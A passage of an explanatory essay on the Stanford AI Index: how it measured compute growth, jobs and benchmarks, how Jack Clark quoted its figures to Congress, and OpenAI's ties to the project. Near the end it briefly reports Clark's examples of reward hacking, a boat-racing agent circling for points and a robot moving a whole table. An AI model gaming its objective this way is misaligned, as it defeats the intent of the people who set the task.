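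The research group Epoch AI avoided some of this problem by looking only at frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4.2 a year. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3, because the period then starts from a higher point.

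Extrapolated over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time implies growth of about 205,000-fold, while a 5.7-month doubling time implies about 1,500-fold. OpenAI had cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but the Index's summary gave the trend without that caution.

Epoch AI's more recent *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's entire chip fleet, measured by electrical power, triples each year. This does not show that growth in training runs has slowed to that rate, because the fleet also runs products for customers and newer chips generally do more calculation for the same power.

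### The 2019 workshop

The Index's organisers knew that measuring AI was difficult. From more than 40 presentations at the October workshop, Mishra and colleagues later drew out six problems:

1. How to define AI.
2. How to measure technical progress and what contributes to it.
3. How to use and improve bibliometric data.
4. How to measure AI's economic effects, especially on jobs.
5. How to measure its effects on society, including sustainable development and human rights.
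6. How to measure the risks of systems in use, such as fake videos, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The definition affects nearly everything else. The economist Susan Woodward asked whether an AI company is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both, and the answer changes any total for investment. Counts of AI jobs also depend on the definition, as the servo motors show. Researchers were using job postings to estimate AI adoption anyway, because surveys were slower and more expensive.

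Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, said that governments care about distant outcomes, such as what people earn years after a training programme, but cannot wait that long to judge the policy. They need short-term measures that predict the long-term result. She warned that improving a short-term measure can sometimes work against the long-term goal.

Using tests to measure technical progress carried the risk that researchers would get better at the test without getting better at the task. Mohsen Bayati told the workshop that this was one of the main reasons hospitals and clinics had not adopted many methods with promising published results. The methods did not fit the constraints of real healthcare.

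### Benchmarks that wore out

AI systems soon matched human scores on the Index's language benchmarks. GLUE, a set of nine language tests, came out in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best systems outscored non-expert humans. Its creators launched a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. Within five months, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it, against a human score of 89.8. By the 2021 report, AI had reached human level on SuperGLUE too.

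Perrault and colleagues warned that successful models might be exploiting statistical patterns in the test data, and might do well on some tasks while reasoning badly on others. Sam Bowman, whose group developed both benchmarks, told them that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way".

The human scores were also less reliable than they looked. SuperGLUE's came from crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and ImageNet's came from a single person. Christopher Potts, another speaker at the workshop, said such comparisons often underestimate what people can do.

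Another problem is that a report that relies on benchmarks will tend to show progress. As Perrault and colleagues pointed out, many benchmarks exist because developers can build systems that at least partly solve them. The 2019 report included one counterexample, the Omniglot Challenge, which tests whether a single model can learn new concepts and use them in several ways. Over three years, AI had improved notably on one of its five tasks and less on the other four.

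For the 2021 report, the Index tried a measure of automated theorem proving that let the set of problems change over time and gave each system credit for its share of what a group of systems could do together. The measure suits a field with many competing programs, but it does not show how well any of them would work outside the tests. The 2026 edition covers more ambitious tests of reasoning, safety and real-world tasks, whose results Stanford HAI describes as "increasingly difficult to rely on".

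## Putting the figures before policymakers

Clark quoted AI Index figures to Congress in 2018 and 2019 and discussed more of them in a January 2020 interview. He reported most of them accurately, but they usually supported only part of his argument.

### Job listings and PhD funding

Citing the first Index report, Clark told a House subcommittee in April 2018 that the job site Indeed listed 4.5 times as many American jobs requiring AI skills as in 2013. He argued that demand for these skills was outstripping supply. Companies were hiring academics and recruiting students earlier, while universities lacked the money to keep up with applications. He therefore wanted the government to fund more PhD places.

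The Index had measured growth in the share of jobs requiring AI skills, not their number, so if Indeed's total listings also grew, the number of AI jobs rose by more than 4.5 times. A bigger problem was that the Index gave the growth without the share itself. The Economic Policy Institute's *How big is AI-related employment?*, a blog post apparently by the Washington think tank's economist Lawrence Mishel, called this "extremely misleading hype".

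Using data from Indeed, the Economic Policy Institute estimated that AI jobs made up about 0.10 percent of postings in late 2017. Dividing that share by 4.5 gave 0.022 percent for early 2013. If the same shares applied to employment, the country would have had about 32,000 AI jobs in 2013 and 155,000 in 2017.

These estimates are rough. Indeed Hiring Lab (2018), the site's research arm, counted a handful of job titles, such as "machine learning engineer", and said that data scientists made up a large part of the total. That leaves out people who use AI under another title and includes data scientists who mostly do ordinary statistics. The think tank's estimate for 2013 also assumes that this count, a follow-up to Indeed's work for the Index, was comparable to the earlier one.

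The criticism weakens the Index's presentation more than Clark's argument, because a tiny share of the national job market can still be large compared with the number of people universities train. But job listings measure only demand, and many data science jobs do not need a PhD.

Clark had better evidence in a footnote. The University of California, Berkeley, received 474 applications for AI PhDs in 2011 and admitted 13 students. In 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46. Applications grew 4.7-fold and admissions 3.5-fold, so Berkeley had expanded a lot but was still turning away far more people. These figures cover only one university and do not show how many of the rejected applicants were good enough to admit. The Index's finding that most new AI PhDs were going into industry would have helped Clark more, but it wasn't published until December 2019.

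The Index became clearer about the size of the AI job market. In December 2018 Shoham and colleagues noted that AI jobs were still a very small part of the openings for computer engineers. The 2019 report used Burning Glass data to give AI's share of job postings, which rose from 0.3 percent in 2012 to 0.8 percent in 2019. Because Burning Glass defined AI jobs more broadly than Indeed, its share was about eight times as high but grew much more slowly, 2.7-fold over seven years. The Index still publishes the share, and Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2025) reproduces its figures for 2014 to 2024.

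### "Good enough" for whom?

In his written testimony of 26 June 2019, Clark cited two benchmark results from the Index. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72 percent in 2010 to above 97 percent in 2017, and accuracy on a major speech recognition benchmark rose from 84 percent in 2011 to 95 percent in 2017. He argued that gains like these had taken many systems from "barely usable" to "good enough" for the real world, and that the systems therefore needed scrutiny.

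Clark described the ImageNet result carefully and included its top-5 rule. Errors on images fell by about nine-tenths, and errors on speech by about two-thirds.

Benchmark scores do not show whether anyone was using the systems, so Clark relied partly on companies' statements for evidence of use. He suggested 2017 as a turning point because Google had started to describe itself as an "AI first" company and other large firms had made similar commitments. The Index had little better evidence, since its committee had struggled to find data on deployment.

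In the 2018 report, from which Clark took the image figures, Shoham and colleagues warned that results at or above human level "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". Clark thought progress on ImageNet loosely tracked progress on tasks such as analysing security footage. The two positions are compatible, because developers can use the same techniques to train a new system for each task. But the ImageNet score does not show how much the security systems had improved, or whether they were good enough for any particular use.

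The case for scrutiny needed error rates broken down by group. Joy Buolamwini told the same hearing that an Amazon product she tested had an error rate of 0 percent for white men and 31 percent for women of colour, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript. If women of colour made up a tenth of the people in a test and the system made no errors on anyone else, its overall accuracy would be 96.9 percent, almost the same as the ImageNet score that Clark quoted.

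Clark made a similar point with studies of face recognition and of household products from poor countries, none of which came from the Index. So he used the Index's figures to help explain why companies might want to deploy AI, and other people's research to give Congress a reason to worry about it.

Clark left both Index results out of his five-minute spoken statement. The only figure on technical progress he read to the committee was OpenAI's own, the 300,000-fold growth in training compute. Anderson's (2019) summary of the hearing for the Computing Research Association, *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI*, covers bias and research funding but none of these numbers. Committee members who did not read the written testimony may never have seen the Index's results.

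### China in the January 2020 interview

By January 2020 Clark had been visiting Washington every five or six weeks for two years. He told Datamation he kept hearing there that the Chinese could not invent things and only stole them. As someone who read the research papers, he thought this was "very wrong". He was most surprised by how equal the leading countries were in the new Index, with the United States and China "much closer to peers" in research than many people assumed.

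The Index's data supports him on the amount of research. According to the 2019 report, China passed the United States in number of papers as early as 2006. Shoham and colleagues reported that the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, accepted 268 papers from the United States and 265 from China. The acceptance rates were further apart, at 29 percent for American papers and 21 percent for Chinese ones.

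Clark said that Chinese papers were "a bit less quality" than American and European ones, which understated the gap, at least as measured by citations. In the 2019 report, American papers had about 50 percent more citation impact than Chinese papers. But China was catching up. Relative to the world average, its AI authors received 44 percent more citations in 2016 than in 2000.

Neither measure deals directly with theft. Citations show that other researchers found Chinese work useful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China only copies. But universities contributed to about 92 percent of China's AI papers in 2017, while accusations of stealing technology often concern companies, which could copy American products even as universities published original research. The Index was good evidence against the sweeping version of the belief Clark described, but weak evidence about Chinese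 industry.

On jobs, Clark thought the main problem was missing data. He said policymakers were "kind of blind", and that finding out how AI was affecting employment would take something like a census of each industry. He hoped governments could use that information to identify the kinds of jobs that would grow and train people for them. Although the Index already had figures that challenged a mistaken view of Chinese research, governments could not yet use it to decide whom to retrain.

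### Who else quoted the Index

Others were using the Index within weeks of its first report. In December, the World Economic Forum (2017) told readers that studying AI could help them find work. It reported that openings for machine learning and deep learning skills on the job site Monster had more than doubled in a year, and that venture capital investment in AI startups had risen sixfold since 2000.

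In a much less excited response to the same report, an opinion writer in SupplyChainBrain argued that current AI did not deserve to be called intelligent because it relied on brute computing power and was limited by its training data. The Index counted 18,664 AI papers in 2016, but that count could not show whether AI was intelligent.

*AI and the Economy* (Furman and Seamans, 2018) reviewed evidence of growing AI activity, then considered policies such as a specialised AI regulator, stronger antitrust enforcement and a universal basic income. It also recommended the Index as a source of interesting facts, which is how the Economic Policy Institute's blogger found the job figure.

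The OECD's AI policy site published an article by Stanford HAI, *HAI Institute’s latest AI Index Report*, that gave more than a dozen findings from the 2019 edition. The article gave the Index a way to reach officials, but a disclaimer underneath says that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's.

Clark later had a more direct connection to the OECD. His biography at the Center for a New American Security, *Jack Clark*, lists him as co-chair of both the Index and the OECD's working group on classifying and defining AI systems. His role in the working group probably gave him more influence over how officials thought about AI than an article on the website did, but it does not show that the group relied on the Index.

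Readers also repeated the Index's mistakes. The 88-second training time, which should probably have been 77, appears in the OECD article, the Datamation interview and VentureBeat's coverage of the 2019 report. Few readers would have had a reason to check it against the original benchmark results, and the 11-second difference is unlikely to matter to any policy.

Showing that a figure changed a decision is much harder than showing that somebody quoted it. Congress was already discussing some of the spending Clark supported in June 2019. Representative Daniel Lipinski told him at the hearing that he had introduced a bill on AI research, and Clark's testimony praised another bill that would give NIST more money. The figures did not prompt these proposals, though they may have made them easier to defend.

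The Index's data also suggests that politicians were paying attention to AI before the Index existed. Shoham and colleagues found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments had spiked since 2016, the year before the first report.

### Country comparisons and talk of a race

Tables that compare countries can encourage politicians to treat AI as a race. The members of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology who heard Clark in June 2019 were already inclined to do so. According to the transcript, Representative Jim Baird warned that the United States "must remain the leader in AI" or let countries with different values set the standards. Representative Frank Lucas referred to warnings that the country could lose its "narrow global advantage".

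Clark used this language too. In 2018 he argued that funding PhDs would help the United States remain the global leader in AI education, and he opened that argument with the Index's job figure. In 2020 he told Datamation that the United States and China were in "a significant competition". Evidence that China was nearly level with the United States could make Americans less complacent, but it could just as easily alarm people who wanted to stay ahead.

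When the 2019 report came out, Shoham told VentureBeat that adding up some numbers and declaring the United States first and China second was tempting but would "distort things". The Index published its comparison tool instead. Per-person figures drew attention to smaller countries such as Finland, Singapore and Israel. Israel produced more deep learning research per person than any other country.

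The totals did not always show two countries leading the field either. Europe led in AI papers in 2017, and South Korea and Japan came second and third in AI patents in 2014. Clark described "a bunch of peer nations", not just two.

This is a reasonable defence, but it has limits. Users who can choose the weights can pick ones that put their own country first, or that make its lead look at risk. And Stanford's highlights still included the finding that China had passed the United States in papers, which is a ranking on one measure.

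Shoham also objected to the timing. He called a ranking "way premature" but thought something like one would eventually be a good idea. In November 2024 Stanford HAI used the tool to publish an overall ranking of 36 countries. It put the United States first and China second, the same order Shoham had used five years earlier to illustrate what the Index was avoiding.

### OpenAI's interests

Stanford called the Index an independent initiative and promised unbiased data. OpenAI, meanwhile, had a seat on the steering committee, sponsored the project and supplied the data for the Index's chart of training compute. OpenAI's policy director also quoted Index results to lawmakers. VentureBeat described the 2019 report as compiled by Stanford "in collaboration with people from OpenAI".

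The article on the OECD site describes the report as an independent initiative within Stanford's institute, led by people from universities and industry. "Independent" here seems to refer to how Stanford organised the project. It does not rule out ties to companies, so it may have meant less than readers assumed.

Two of the other witnesses in June 2019 explained why such ties matter, although neither was talking about the Index. Meredith Whittaker told the committee that much of what the public knew about AI came from AI companies' marketing departments. Buolamwini asked Congress to fund research "without conflict of interest" and suggested a 0.5 percent tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, which she estimated would raise more than $4 billion.

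The 2018 report's list of human-level achievements shows how a conflict could arise. Shoham and colleagues added four that year:

- DeepMind's agents for a capture-the-flag video game.
- OpenAI's team of programs for the strategy game Dota 2.
- Google's system for grading prostate cancer.
- Microsoft's system for translating Chinese news into English.

DeepMind belongs to Google, so all four came from companies that sponsored the Index at some point. OpenAI's entry was also a doubtful choice for the list, because its programs had beaten only amateur teams, under restricted rules.

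These companies were producing many of the field's best-known results, so people with no ties to them might have made much the same list. The report also stated plainly that OpenAI's system had failed to beat a professional team and was "not yet superhuman", which suggests that the committee was not trying to flatter OpenAI.

The committee's membership gave some protection, because five of its nine members in 2018 and 2019 worked at universities and OpenAI could not outvote them. But Clark was the only member listed as working for a company that developed advanced AI, and he had been one of four members on the original committee. A member can also influence a report without winning a vote, for example by suggesting a dataset that nobody else has.

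Having several sponsors made the Index less dependent on OpenAI, but the funding was no less commercial, since Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, the owner of Toutiao, all had large AI businesses. Their rivalry would have made it harder to favour one of them openly, but they all stood to benefit from a report that made AI look important and fast-moving.

Clark was open about his two roles. He mentioned the Index in his 2018 testimony and in both of his June 2019 testimonies, including the one on fake video to the House intelligence committee. He also told Congress about failures in OpenAI's own work. His examples of AI going wrong included an OpenAI system that drove a virtual boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a simulated OpenAI robot that moved a whole table when it was supposed to slide a puck.

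His arguments fit his employer's interests in some ways. More PhD graduates would help every AI laboratory hire, and figures showing rapid progress made OpenAI's work seem more important. But many academics wanted the same funding, and a company with no commercial products had little to gain from calling for tests of other companies' systems. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed or suppressed a figure.

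The best safeguard was that outsiders could check the work. The 2018 report has an appendix with the numbers behind nearly every graph, and Stanford put all the raw data for the 2019 report online. Without that kind of access, the critic of the 2017 job figure had to go to Indeed for the underlying data.
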